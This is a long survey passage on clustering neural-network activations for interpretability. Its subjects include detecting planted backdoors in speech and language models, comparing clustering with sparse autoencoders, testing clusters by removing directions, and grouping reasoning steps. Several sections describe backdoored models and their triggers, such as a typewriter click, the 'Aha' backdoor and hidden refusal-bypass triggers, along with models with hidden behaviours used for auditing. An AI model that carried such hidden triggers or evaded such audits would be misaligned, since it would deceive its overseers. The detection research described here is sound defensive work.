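A speech language model takes a recording and a written question and produces a written answer. Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025), in *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, trained such models to report a speaker's words, gender, age and emotion. In each experiment they poisoned one of the four tasks, using the click of a typewriter key as the trigger. In the emotion task, for example, a recording with the click was labeled "angry". With the study's main audio component, the click produced the planted answer more than 93% of the time in every task.

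Fortier and colleagues then followed Chen and colleagues' approach, using PCA to reduce the audio component's activations to 20 dimensions and then splitting them into two clusters. The method failed on all four tasks. The clusters mostly separated men from women, except when gender was the poisoned task. In the age task, one cluster was 98% male, and only 35% of its recordings were poisoned.

In every task, using four clusters instead of two put the poisoned recordings in a cluster of their own. The other clusters still reflected other information, and in the emotion task, 84% of the recordings in one of them were of people saying "It's eleven o'clock". The click was a pattern in the activations but not the strongest one, so a researcher who stopped at two clusters would have named them "men" and "women" and missed the rule. Fortier and colleagues found the right number of clusters by trial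 and error, helped by knowing which recordings they had poisoned.

Chen and colleagues had also tested their method on mixed classes, and it worked. In one experiment they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. Two clusters separated the poisoned images with 99.9% accuracy and didn't split the class by digit. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network had no reason to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8, because both had the same label. The speech models had to learn the difference between men and women, because reporting gender was one of their tasks. This probably explains much of the difference in results. PCA may also have contributed, since Chen and colleagues had found ICA more effective and Fortier and colleagues don't report trying it.

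Earlier image studies raised similar doubts. In *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) describe work in which k-means with two clusters separated poisoned images well when the planted pattern was easy to see, but often did poorly when it was subtle. A Gaussian mixture that set the number of clusters automatically improved the results.

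### Separation in the last layer of a language model

Other evidence suggests that triggered inputs can be easy to tell apart from normal ones in a large language model. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it begin its answers with "Aha" when the prompt contained a phrase about the current year. They used t-SNE to map the vector of each prompt's last token at different layers. In the last layer, prompts with the trigger formed groups clearly separate from normal prompts. In layer 17, a middle layer, the patterns were complicated and hard to describe.

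This doesn't contradict the speech result, because Lin and colleagues coloured the points using the known answer and looked at the map, rather than using an algorithm to find the groups without that answer. A map can show two groups clearly even if k-means would divide the points differently.

The separation is also not very surprising. The last token's vector in the last layer determines the next token, and answers to triggered prompts begin with "Aha", so the vectors for those prompts should be far from the others in that layer whatever happens in earlier ones. The older film-review experiment is better evidence that clustering can reveal different reasons for the same answer, because both groups had the same label and the clusters couldn't simply reflect different outputs.

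### When a rule is strong enough to form a cluster

The formula for Ward's criterion also helps estimate when k-means will find a planted rule. If a share $q$ of $n$ examples follows the rule, and their centroid is a distance $d$ from the centroid of the rest, separating the two groups lowers the squared error by

$$n\,q(1-q)\,d^2$$

Other differences between the examples can lower the error more than the rule does. In the speech transcription task, 500 of 10,500 recordings were poisoned, which makes $q(1-q)$ about 0.045. If half the speakers are women, the same factor for gender is 0.25. For the rule to lower the error as much as gender, the poisoned recordings would have to be about 2.3 times as far from the others as men's recordings are from women's.

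The formula also helps explain why clustering pixels worked better when more of the images were poisoned. Raising the poisoned share from 10% to 33% increases $q(1-q)$ from 0.09 to 0.22, so at the same distance, separating the poisoned images lowers the error about two and a half times as much.

PCA has the same bias towards common patterns. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a language model that normally refused harmful requests but complied when a trigger was present. They ran PCA on the activations for 626 prompts without the trigger, half of them harmful, together with some harmful prompts that contained it. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were only 10. The model and its hidden rule were the same in both cases, but the factor $q(1-q)$ was about 14 times smaller with 10 triggered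 prompts.

So clustering can find a rule that accounts for much of the variation in activity, but it can miss one that doesn't, even if that rule completely determines some of the outputs. A researcher who clusters a classifier's activations and finds only topics can't conclude that the classifier ignores politeness. Trying larger values of $k$ helps, as it did with the speech models. It may also help to cluster known groups separately, such as men and women, much as Chen and colleagues did with each label.

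Neither remedy works if the sentences don't contain the pattern. Chen and colleagues had the poisoned training set, but someone who receives only a finished model usually doesn't, as Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They instead train a second model, assumed to be clean, to reproduce the first model's activations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the activations still differ. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger can also stand out, so the test prompts don't have to include the trigger.

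### Planted rules and natural patterns

Planted behaviours have since become a common way to test tools for examining language models. *AuditBench* (2026) compares these tools on models with deliberately hidden behaviours. *Pando* (2026) uses models that follow a known decision tree, so researchers can check a tool's answer exactly.

A method that finds planted rules may not find patterns that a model learns from ordinary data. According to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), it is unclear whether the benefits measured on planted behaviours extend to natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that one interpretability tool's performance varied substantially with the training method used to plant a behaviour, even when the behaviour was equally strong.

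The film-review signature is an extreme case because it is a single invented word that always appears in the same place and always goes with a false label. Politeness strategies vary in wording and strength, often occur together, and predict the label only some of the time. Such patterns will probably form less distinct clusters than the 479 signed reviews did, so the 100% detection rate is closer to an upper limit than to what a researcher should expect from natural text.

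## Testing whether the model relies on a cluster's pattern

In the poisoning experiments, researchers could confirm that a network used the planted rule by giving it the trigger. Natural patterns need a similar check. A cluster of thanks in a politeness classifier shows that thanking affects the hidden activity, but not that the output depends on it. The way to find out is to change the sentence or its activations and see whether the output changes too. (Adding a discovered pattern to a different classifier, as in the politeness study, only shows that the pattern helps predict the label.)

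### Editing the sentence

The simplest test is to remove the pattern from a sentence, leave the rest unchanged, and check whether the model's output and the sentence's nearest cluster change. The following example and its figures are invented.

| Version of the request | Nearest cluster | Probability of "polite" |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks for your edit. Can you add a source? | Thanks | 0.91 |
| Your edit. Can you add a source? | Direct questions | 0.48 |
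| I saw your edit. Can you add a source? | Direct questions | 0.55 |
| I appreciate your edit. Can you add a source? | Thanks | 0.86 |

Deleting "thanks for" lowers the probability by 0.43 and moves the request to another cluster, but it also leaves the fragment "Your edit", which may sound curt. Replacing it with the neutral "I saw" avoids this problem, so the resulting drop of 0.36 is a better estimate of the effect of the thanks. The last version doesn't contain "thanks for" but stays in the cluster and remains polite, so this network seems to respond to gratitude in general.

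A researcher would repeat this for many sentences in the cluster and add thanks to requests that lack them. If an edit moves a request to a different cluster but doesn't change the output, the network detects the thanks but doesn't rely on them for that request. It may still rely on them elsewhere, since a request that also contains "please" can still be polite without the thanks.

In *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024), a version of BERT trained on film reviews labelled a negative sentence positive. The sentence's cluster contained mixed opinions. Replacing "laughing" with "kidding" corrected the label and moved the sentence to a cluster of negative opinions. This is weak evidence that the cluster mattered, because the researchers found the edit with a program that searches for changes that flip the label. Also, 78% of the clusters in BERT's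 last layer came almost entirely from sentences with one label, so a new label would usually mean a new cluster anyway.

### Removing a direction from the activations

Editing the sentence changes the activity of many neurons, so we can't tell which part of that activity affected the output. A more targeted test keeps the sentence the same and removes the cluster's direction from its activation vector. The usual method is orthogonal projection, which Acevedo and colleagues used to remove syntax. For a direction $v$, it replaces the vector $x$ with $x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$, and the rest of the network runs on $x'$.

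The result depends heavily on the choice of $v$. In the earlier two-neuron centring example, the thanks were at (11, 2) and (9, 2) and the blunt commands at (11, -2) and (9, -2). Suppose the network classifies a sentence as polite when the second number is positive. The centroid of the thanks is (10, 2), and removing that direction from (11, 2) leaves about (0.04, -0.19). Almost nothing remains, because the centroid consists mostly of the offset that every sentence shares. The label also changes to impolite, although the remaining activity contains hardly any evidence for either label.

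A better direction is (0, 4), the centroid of the thanks minus the centroid of the commands. The subtraction cancels their shared offset, so removing this direction from (11, 2) removes only the difference between thanks and commands, leaving (11, 0).

### Explaining a prediction by its clusters

The 2024 study introduced LACOAT, a method for explaining individual predictions. It first uses Ward's method to cluster the vectors of words and CLS tokens from the training data. For a new sentence, it finds the most influential tokens with integrated gradients, a form of saliency that combines the gradients at 500 points between a vector of zeros and the real vector. It assigns these tokens to clusters and presents the clusters as the explanation.

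In the last layer of a sentence classifier, the influential token is CLS, because the classifier predicts the label from the vector at that position. CLS is the same symbol in every input, so only the rest of the sentence can make its vectors differ. A cluster of CLS vectors is therefore a cluster of sentences, and LACOAT displays five randomly chosen sentences from it instead of a list of words.

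To test the explanations, Yu and colleagues subtracted the cluster's average vector from the sentence's CLS vector in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

| Task | Original accuracy | Cluster's vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 96.1% |
| Toxic comments | 91.6% | 51.8% | 91.9% |
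| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 88.1% |

For film reviews, subtracting the cluster's vector changed 44% of the labels, compared with 0.14% for a random vector. The effect on the last task was much smaller, perhaps because the evidence for an answer is spread over several clusters.

These results reveal less about particular patterns than they seem to. About 95% of RoBERTa's sentiment clusters came almost entirely from reviews with one label, so subtracting a cluster's average also subtracts most of what positive or negative reviews have in common. Accuracy then falls close to chance. This shows that the model relies on the activity that distinguishes positive from negative reviews, as we would expect of a sentiment classifier, but not that it relies on a narrower pattern, such as praise for the actors. To test for the narrower pattern, a researcher could subtract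 the average of another positive cluster instead and see whether the effect is smaller.

### Removing learned vectors

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* replaces ordinary clusters with a learned list of 400 vectors. The method assigns each word's activations in one layer to a vector on the list, and trains a small network to predict the activations in a later layer using those vectors. The resulting groups should therefore reflect information still present later in the model.

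*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* reports a test that removes one direction from each sentence's activations by projection. The direction is that of the vector assigned to the sentence's most influential word. A probe trained on the unchanged activations then predicts the label from what is left. On film reviews with RoBERTa, the probe's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 5.9%. Removing a LACOAT cluster's direction instead lowered it to 62.7%.

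An accuracy of 5.9% is suspicious for a task with two labels, because a probe with no information would be right about half the time. The changed activations must still contain information about the label, but the probe mostly assigns the opposite label. Removing a direction can cause this when the direction combines the shared offset with a stronger sign of politeness than the sentence has. In the two-neuron example, removing the direction (10, 4) from (11, 2) leaves about (0.83, -2.07), which looks like a clear command. The published accuracy may reflect the same kind of overcorrection, in which case it exaggerates how much the identified pattern matters.

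As a control, the study also removed vectors assigned to other words. For RoBERTa on news topics, accuracy fell from 72.8% to 9.9% after removing the sentence's own vector, to 28.6% after removing another vector from the list, and to 68.8% after removing a random direction. Removing an unrelated vector thus caused a drop about 70% as large as removing the sentence's own, perhaps because the vectors on the list share a large offset. The sentence's own vector had the larger effect in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Qwen on news topics, where removing the other vectors reduced accuracy more.

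The test is also limited because the probe is a separate classifier. The drop shows that the probe relied on the removed direction, but the model's later layers never processed the changed activations, so the model might have responded differently.

VQLC, which Yu and colleagues proposed in February 2026, learns a similar list from a single layer. A revised version of the study tested it on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. Removing the assigned vector from the last layer changed confidence by about 0.73 in RoBERTa, 0.20 in Qwen and 0.03 in Llama. The table shows how many predicted labels changed in this test and in the same test on k-means and LACOAT clusters.

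| Model | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.5% | 82.7% | 82.9% |
| BERT | 87.9% | 33.6% | 88.1% |
| Llama | 35.4% | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen | 19.6% | 20.4% | 19.0% |

VQLC produced the largest change in confidence in six of nine combinations of model and dataset, including five of the six with Qwen or Llama. Yu and colleagues conclude that it is particularly good at finding relevant directions in these decoder models, but they don't explain why the effects are much smaller in them than in RoBERTa. The difference in training is a likely reason. They trained RoBERTa on the news categories, so its final activations mainly need to separate four labels. They only prompted Qwen and Llama, whose final activations have to select the next token from a large vocabulary.

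The two measures also give different results for Llama, where 35% of the labels changed but the average confidence barely did. Unless increases and decreases cancelled out, the average change in confidence for those labels was at most 0.03/0.35, or about 0.09. Many of these predictions must have been close to a tie, so a slight disturbance changed them.

The ranking of the methods isn't stable either. The original version of the study measured a probe's accuracy, and k-means had the largest effect in five of the six combinations with Qwen or Llama. VQLC also changed between the versions, so we can't tell how much of the reversal comes from the new measure. Neither version compares the methods with a random direction, and three methods with nearly identical effects could all be removing the same shared offset.

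### Choosing a fair control

Removing any direction can damage information unrelated to the cluster. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) therefore compares removing the directions that encode a linguistic property with removing the same number of random directions. It treats the result as evidence that the model uses the property only if removing the property's directions does more damage.

This control has overturned apparent findings. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that random removal did more damage than INLP, an older removal method, in two of three cases. INLP trains a linear classifier to detect a property, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this until detection fails. Mean projection and LEACE, which are more precise, passed the test. Mean projection removes the differences between the groups' average vectors,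 and LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the property. Performance also recovered better with mean projection and LEACE when the researchers restored the property, which suggests that these methods had removed little else.

For a cluster, mean projection removes the difference between the cluster's average and the average of the other sentences, as with (0, 4) above. It is simple and fast, and it avoids the shared offset problem.

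A random direction can still be too weak a control. In a space of 768 dimensions, removing a random direction removes only 1/768 (0.13%) of an activation's squared length on average, while removing an uncentred centroid's direction can remove nearly all of it. Making the random vector longer doesn't help, because projection depends only on the vector's direction. The control should remove about as much of the activation as the cluster's direction does.

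The baseline direction should also resemble real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that real activations vary more along some directions than others, and proposes using the difference between two real activations as a baseline. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, average 30 such differences between randomly paired texts. The equivalent for clusters is to pick random groups with as many sentences as the real clusters and calculate their directions in the same way.

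Even with a good control, removing one pattern can weaken another that overlaps with it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) shows that if two directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$, removing one leaves only $1-\rho^2$ of the other's squared length. If the directions for thanks and greetings have a similarity of 0.6, removing thanks leaves 64% of the squared length for greetings, and with a similarity of 0.9, it leaves only 19%. A fall in politeness after removing thanks could therefore come partly from weakened greetings.

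A different linear transformation can remove thanks and preserve greetings exactly, but it has to amplify some other activity by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, or about 2.3 when $\rho$ is 0.9. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) studies ways to limit such side effects. For a small set of clusters, it may be easier to check directly whether removing one direction also changes how the network responds to sentences from the other clusters.

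### Stable regions in activation space

The effect of changing a language model's activations depends on the size of the change as well as its direction. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found that small changes often have almost no effect until they cross a border, where the output changes sharply. If clusters correspond to the regions between these borders, they would reflect distinctions that the model makes.

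The experiment used pairs of prompts. Janiak and colleagues recorded the last token's activations after the first layer, $A$ for one prompt and $B$ for the other, and moved from $A$ to $B$ in small steps. At each step they ran the remaining layers, $F$, and measured

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(A + \alpha(B - A)) \rVert$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. One pair consisted of "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in". The output stayed nearly constant, jumped, and then stayed nearly constant again. For a pair that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a steady rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that similar prompts probably share a region.

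That conclusion rests on three similar and three dissimilar pairs. The evidence for the borders is stronger. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps became sharper in larger models and with more training, while the change was almost steady in networks with random weights. Informal checks on several other model families, except Gemma, gave similar results.

Later work has partly explained the effect. *activation plateaus where and how they emerge*, a 2025 forum post about GPT-2 Large, reports that the jumps sharpen gradually from layer to layer. The jumps disappeared when the researchers froze the output of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. Freezing the attention blocks, which move information between tokens, made little difference.

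Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found the flat areas in six models, including a version of Gemma, and tested whether some directions lead out of them more easily. They built directions from matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and compared each direction with mixtures of two. If a mixture has components $a$ and $b$ along the two directions, scaled so that each direction alone causes a large change at 1, they describe the point where the output changes by

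$$|a|^p + |b|^p = 1$$

With $p = 2$, an equal mixture works as well as either direction alone. A higher value means the model is more sensitive to the original directions than to mixtures of them. The typical value was 2.3 for the matched prompts and about 2 for random directions and principal components. The difference is consistent but small. At $p = 2.3$, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single direction to have the same effect.

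The result for principal components is a reason for caution about clustering, because k-means also follows the directions in which activations vary most, and these aren't necessarily the ones the model treats specially. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also caution that a high $p$ doesn't prove a direction is a real feature, and that the flat areas may just pull unusual activations back towards normal ones.

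Stable regions complicate tests that remove a direction. A change that stays within a region may have no effect even if the model uses the direction, while a slightly larger change may cross the region's border and alter the output sharply. It is therefore safer to remove the direction in stages, such as 25%, 50% and 100%, and compare each stage with a control change of the same size.

None of these studies clustered the activations and compared the clusters' borders with the jumps in output. A researcher could test this by moving in small steps between the activations of sentences in neighbouring clusters and recording where the output changes most. If the jumps usually occur near the cluster borders, and more often than they do near borders between randomly chosen centres, the clusters probably match distinctions that affect the output. If k-means has cut a gradual range from blunt to polite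 in half, there should be no particular jump at the cut.

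## Clustering and sparse autoencoders in large language models

Most researchers now use sparse autoencoders, rather than clustering, to find the patterns a large language model has learned. A sparse autoencoder describes each activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, while clustering assigns each vector to one group. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 return to clustering as an alternative that needs less compute, and some compare the two methods directly.

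### One centroid or a sum of directions

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero. The decoder uses that list to rebuild the vector:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, usually called a feature, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ while keeping most of the numbers in $z$ at zero. Some versions add a penalty for every non-zero number. Others, called top-k autoencoders, keep only the $k$ largest numbers and set the rest to zero.

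K-means is a restricted case of the same formula. It has no constant vector and only one non-zero number, which must be 1, so the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is the nearest centroid.

Suppose a network has one neuron for thanks and one for questions. Sentences that only express thanks have activations near (4, 0), and sentences that only ask a question have activations near (0, 4). The sentence "Thanks for fixing that, could you add a source?" has activations (3, 4). Its squared distance is 17 from the thanks centroid and 9 from the question centroid, so k-means assigns it to the question cluster, and the cluster label omits the thanks. An autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) represents it as 3 units of thanks plus 4 units of question.

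A third cluster for grateful questions would help, but nothing would link it to the cluster for thanks. The number of clusters would also grow quickly. Ten patterns that can each be present or absent have 1,024 combinations, which an autoencoder can describe with ten directions.

This advantage depends on the model representing patterns as directions that add up. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, trace the case for sparse autoencoders to two hypotheses: that models represent concepts as directions, and that they represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the directions overlap and only a few can be active at once. Liu and colleagues object that neither hypothesis explains how the directions relate to concepts people use, which leaves no clear test of whether a feature has captured one. If a concept has no direction but its sentences lie close together,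 as with the local concepts in the BERT study, clustering should describe it better.

Naming a feature works much like naming a neuron, with the same risk of seeing a clear pattern in an arbitrary direction.

### Exemplar Partitioning

Rumbelow's method, Exemplar Partitioning, uses leader clustering, which needs only one pass through the data:

1. Take a sample of activations, centre them, scale them to length 1 and measure the cosine distances between pairs.
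2. Choose a percentile of those distances, such as the first, as the threshold.
3. Go through the activations in order. If the nearest exemplar is within the threshold, add the activation to that exemplar's region. Otherwise, make the activation a new exemplar.
4. Stop when a whole batch (normally 16,384 activations) produces no new exemplars.

An exemplar is a real activation, and it never moves. Rumbelow found that moving averages often drifted towards the overall mean and produced huge regions that contained most of the data. The algorithm also stores the average of each region's members, but doesn't use it to build the regions.

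The method uses a threshold instead of a preset number of clusters. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B-it, a threshold at the eighth percentile produced 226 regions, and one at the first percentile produced 5,796. Building the regions took about a thousandth of the tokens needed to train a comparable sparse autoencoder.

The main weakness is that the regions depend on the order of the data. Suppose three vectors point at 0°, 25° and 60°, and the threshold is 40°. If the vector at 0° comes first, the one at 25° joins its region and the one at 60° starts a new region. If the vector at 25° comes first, both of the others join its region, so there is only one.

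Rumbelow processed the same data in five different orders and paired up the most similar regions. A score calculated from a single run predicted fairly well which regions would reappear (a rank correlation of about 0.68):

$$D_i = \log_{10}(|C_i|\, c_i^2)$$

Here $|C_i|$ is the number of members and $c_i$ is the length of their average vector, which is 1 if they all point the same way and smaller if they spread out. A region with 1,000 members and a $c_i$ of 0.5 scores 2.4, while one with 100 members and a $c_i$ of 0.9 scores 1.9. In the highest-scoring fifth of regions, the average vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.80 to 0.83 with their counterparts from other runs, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 in the lowest fifth. A researcher can therefore use the score to set aside the least stable regions without repeating the clustering.

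To test whether the regions correspond to recognisable concepts, Rumbelow used AxBench, a benchmark with 500 concepts such as "references to debugging processes and tools". For each concept, the test uses 144 labelled texts to choose the best region and 72 new texts to evaluate it. The score is AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Use of the labelled texts | Average AUROC |
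|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fits a direction for each concept | 0.946 |
| Exemplar Partitioning, best setting | Chooses one of 5,796 regions | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Fits a classifier for each concept | 0.931 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best feature | Chooses one of 16,384 features | 0.911 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original feature | None | 0.755 |

The bag-of-words classifier uses only the words a text contains, not the model's activations, yet it beats the best autoencoder features. Vocabulary must therefore be enough to detect most of these concepts, so a high score is weak evidence that a method can find patterns that go beyond words, such as blunt questions. Rumbelow tried ten settings, and only the best one scored above 0.931. The comparison with bag-of-words is slightly unfair to Exemplar Partitioning, though, because the bag-of-words method fits a whole classifier to the labels.

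The benchmark took its concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features. As the last row shows, the feature behind each description was much worse at detecting the concept than the best feature chosen with labels, so many of the descriptions are probably inaccurate or incomplete.

AxBench also doesn't test the grouping itself, because it scores a text by the highest cosine similarity between any of its tokens and the region's average, whether or not that token belongs to the region. The 0.937 shows that cluster averages make good directions for detecting concepts.

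Another of Rumbelow's experiments does use membership. A linear classifier predicted labels such as a text's topic or sentiment from the share of the text's tokens in each region. With 203 regions it reached 82% of the accuracy of a classifier trained on the activations, and with 20,295 it reached 90.5%. These ratios understate the loss, because guessing between two labels is already right half the time.

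Using more regions doesn't solve the problem of a question that also expresses thanks. Rumbelow gives the example of a colour word whose activation depends mostly on the colour, less on the language of the sentence and least on the word's grammatical role. Large regions would separate the colours. Smaller ones would separate French red from English red, and even smaller ones would separate grammatical roles within each language, but no region would contain all the French words.

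Clustering may still reveal a strong hidden pattern. Rumbelow tested 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each trained to give clues about a secret word without using it. For each version, Rumbelow looked for regions that contained activations from the trained version but none from the original model, then ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to each region's average. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one region had the secret word among its top four. Someone who didn't know the word would still have to decide which region to trust, so guessing it would be harder than this result suggests.

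### Telling real clusters from decoys

The 2026 forum post on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used ordinary k-means. Its author divided a random sample of one million of the centred and scaled token vectors into 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two in each of five rounds, which gave 2,048 clusters.

Several of the first 64 clusters were easy to name, including verbs, place names and drug codes. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones, and those split again into objects, spaces, concepts and groups. Other splits made less sense. When the verb cluster split, forms like "is" and "was" appeared on both sides. At the finest level, the word "in" had separate clusters for its use after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence.

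To measure coherence, the author gave a language model two sets of 20 text snippets, each with one token marked. One set came from a single cluster, and the other had one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The model picked the single-cluster set in about 97% of 500 trials. When the sets came from the 65,536 features of a sparse autoencoder, it was right about 79% of the time.

The author points out that the way examples were selected favored clustering, which is a good reason not to conclude from this result that clustering works better. Each real set contained the 20 examples closest to a cluster's centroid or the 20 with the highest activation for a feature. With 64 clusters, each cluster had about 161,000 candidates, so the judge saw only the best 0.01%. Each autoencoder feature had only about 39 candidates, so the judge saw about half of them, including many weak ones. Even with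 2,048 clusters, each cluster would have about 5,000 candidates. Using random members of each cluster and feature would make the test fairer.

The marked tokens also make the task easier. If all 20 real snippets mark the word "in" and the decoys mark 20 different words, the judge can choose correctly without noticing anything else. Grouping tokens by spelling alone would probably score well for the same reason. The 97% score shows that the clusters are coherent, but an untrained network might also produce coherent clusters. The author lists testing this as future work.

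The author also tested whether centroids affect the model's output by replacing the last token's activation with a vector in the direction of a cluster's centroid, at the same distance from the overall mean as the original activation. One prompt ended with the code "import java", which the model normally continued with the name of a Java package. With the centroid of a cluster for "org", it continued with packages that begin with "org". Another prompt stopped mid-sentence at "was". With the centroid for a full stop at the end of a sentence, the model's next word began with a capital letter, as if a new sentence had started.

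In both examples, the centroid worked as a stand-in for a typical token of its cluster. But the author replaced the whole activation, so a single real activation of "org" would probably have had the same effect. A better test of whether the model uses what a cluster's members share would be to remove only the cluster's direction and compare the result with a control.

### A region and a position within it

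Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, keep the clusters but add information about where each activation lies inside its cluster. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers, describes an activation in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_k$ is the region's centre, the columns of $W_k$ are a few directions along which its members vary, $z$ is the position along those directions, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. It is a Gaussian mixture with a simpler covariance matrix. With 768 dimensions, ten directions need only 7,680 values per cluster instead of 295,296, plus a noise term that all clusters share.

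This method could place the grateful question in a region for questions, with an offset towards gratitude, so the description would keep both patterns. But each region has its own directions, so the method would not connect gratitude in questions with gratitude in greetings.

Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, starting from k-means centroids and using ten directions per region. One broad region of Llama contained film and fiction genres, and its directions separated fantasy from television series and detective stories. A narrow region contained the word "National", with directions for sports leagues, historic registers and government committees. Larger themes often covered several regions. For 61% of the regions checked, at least one of the three nearest neighbours had the same theme.

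On average, 96% of the mixture's description was interpretable to a person, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders, but the two figures come from different tests. An autoencoder feature counted as interpretable if its published description was related to the text, while an offset counted if the nearest activations in the region shared a concept that the farthest ones lacked. The test for offsets was probably easier to pass, since nearby activations nearly always have something in common.

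For steering, Shafran and colleagues moved an activation part of the way to a region's centre:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

The model continued the phrase "I think that", and another language model rated how fluent the text was and how well it matched the region's description. The regions' median score was about twice that of autoencoder features in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at one Llama layer. Telling the model which concept to discuss worked better than either method. Poor descriptions may also have lowered the autoencoders' scores, since steering with a feature can't produce a concept that the feature doesn't represent.

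The localisation test measures how well a method can find the part of an activation that carries one piece of information, such as the continent a place is in. A trained procedure selects some of the method's components, and the researchers check whether changing them changes the model's answers as intended. The table gives accuracy in Gemma-2-2B.

| Information | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Mixture, centres only | Best supervised method |
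|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 86% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 64% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 59% | 67.7% |
| Position of the right answer in a list | 64.9% | 80.2% | 39% | 92.0% |

The centres-only column shows how well clustering works without the offsets. The centres are enough for facts about a place, but accuracy on the position of the right answer falls from 80% to 39%. That information must therefore lie in smaller differences between activations in the same region, which a researcher with only the cluster labels would miss.

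The mixture may have had an advantage over the autoencoders, because Shafran and colleagues fitted it to the benchmark's training data and took the autoencoder scores from earlier work.

### Grouping the steps of a model's reasoning

All these methods group tokens. Recent work that groups whole sentences mostly studies reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) averaged the token activations in each step and used k-means to group the averages into 200 clusters. In a 32-billion-parameter model solving school maths problems, one cluster contained multiplications, another contained additions, and a third contained steps that began with "Wait", where the model reconsidered its work.

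Minegishi and colleagues then traced the order in which each solution visited the clusters. The reasoning model returned to an earlier cluster about five times per problem, more often than the model it was based on. They suggest that such loops improve reasoning, but longer solutions will contain more loops by chance. If steps fell into 200 clusters at random, a five-step solution would return to an earlier cluster about 3% of the time, and a 40-step solution about 98% of the time. Comparing solutions of equal length would be more convincing.

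*Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) and *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) cluster reasoning steps by the eigenvalues of a Gram matrix, which holds the dot products between token vectors. The later paper uses a cumulative matrix, so its eigenvalues probably cover all the tokens up to that step. The eigenvalues add up to the total squared length of those token vectors, which grows with every token. Without a correction for this growth, the clusters may partly reflect how far the model is through its answer.

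Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They clustered its reasoning sentences by their average activations. After the model settled on a move, clusters associated with solving the problem and confirming the move became more common, and clusters associated with reading the grid became rarer. Progress through the reasoning doesn't fully explain such changes. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model settled on a move, but only 5.9% of sentences from similar positions in the same decisions.

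This doesn't show that the clustered activity affects the move. In a separate test, Okcu and colleagues added a direction associated with a particular move to the activations. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of equal length.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, combined clustering with sparse autoencoders. They averaged the activations in each sentence, then trained autoencoders with only 5 to 50 directions, which kept the list of categories short enough to read. At most three directions could be active for any sentence, so a sentence could have up to three labels. They did this for nine reasoning models, using 430,122 sentences from answers to exam-style questions.

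To name each category, a language model read 100 top-activating sentences and 100 random ones. In the smallest model, the ten categories included doing arithmetic, defining symbols, stating known equations and announcing the answer. Another, "Legal Findings and Conclusions", looks more like a subject than a type of reasoning, so some topics still formed their own categories.

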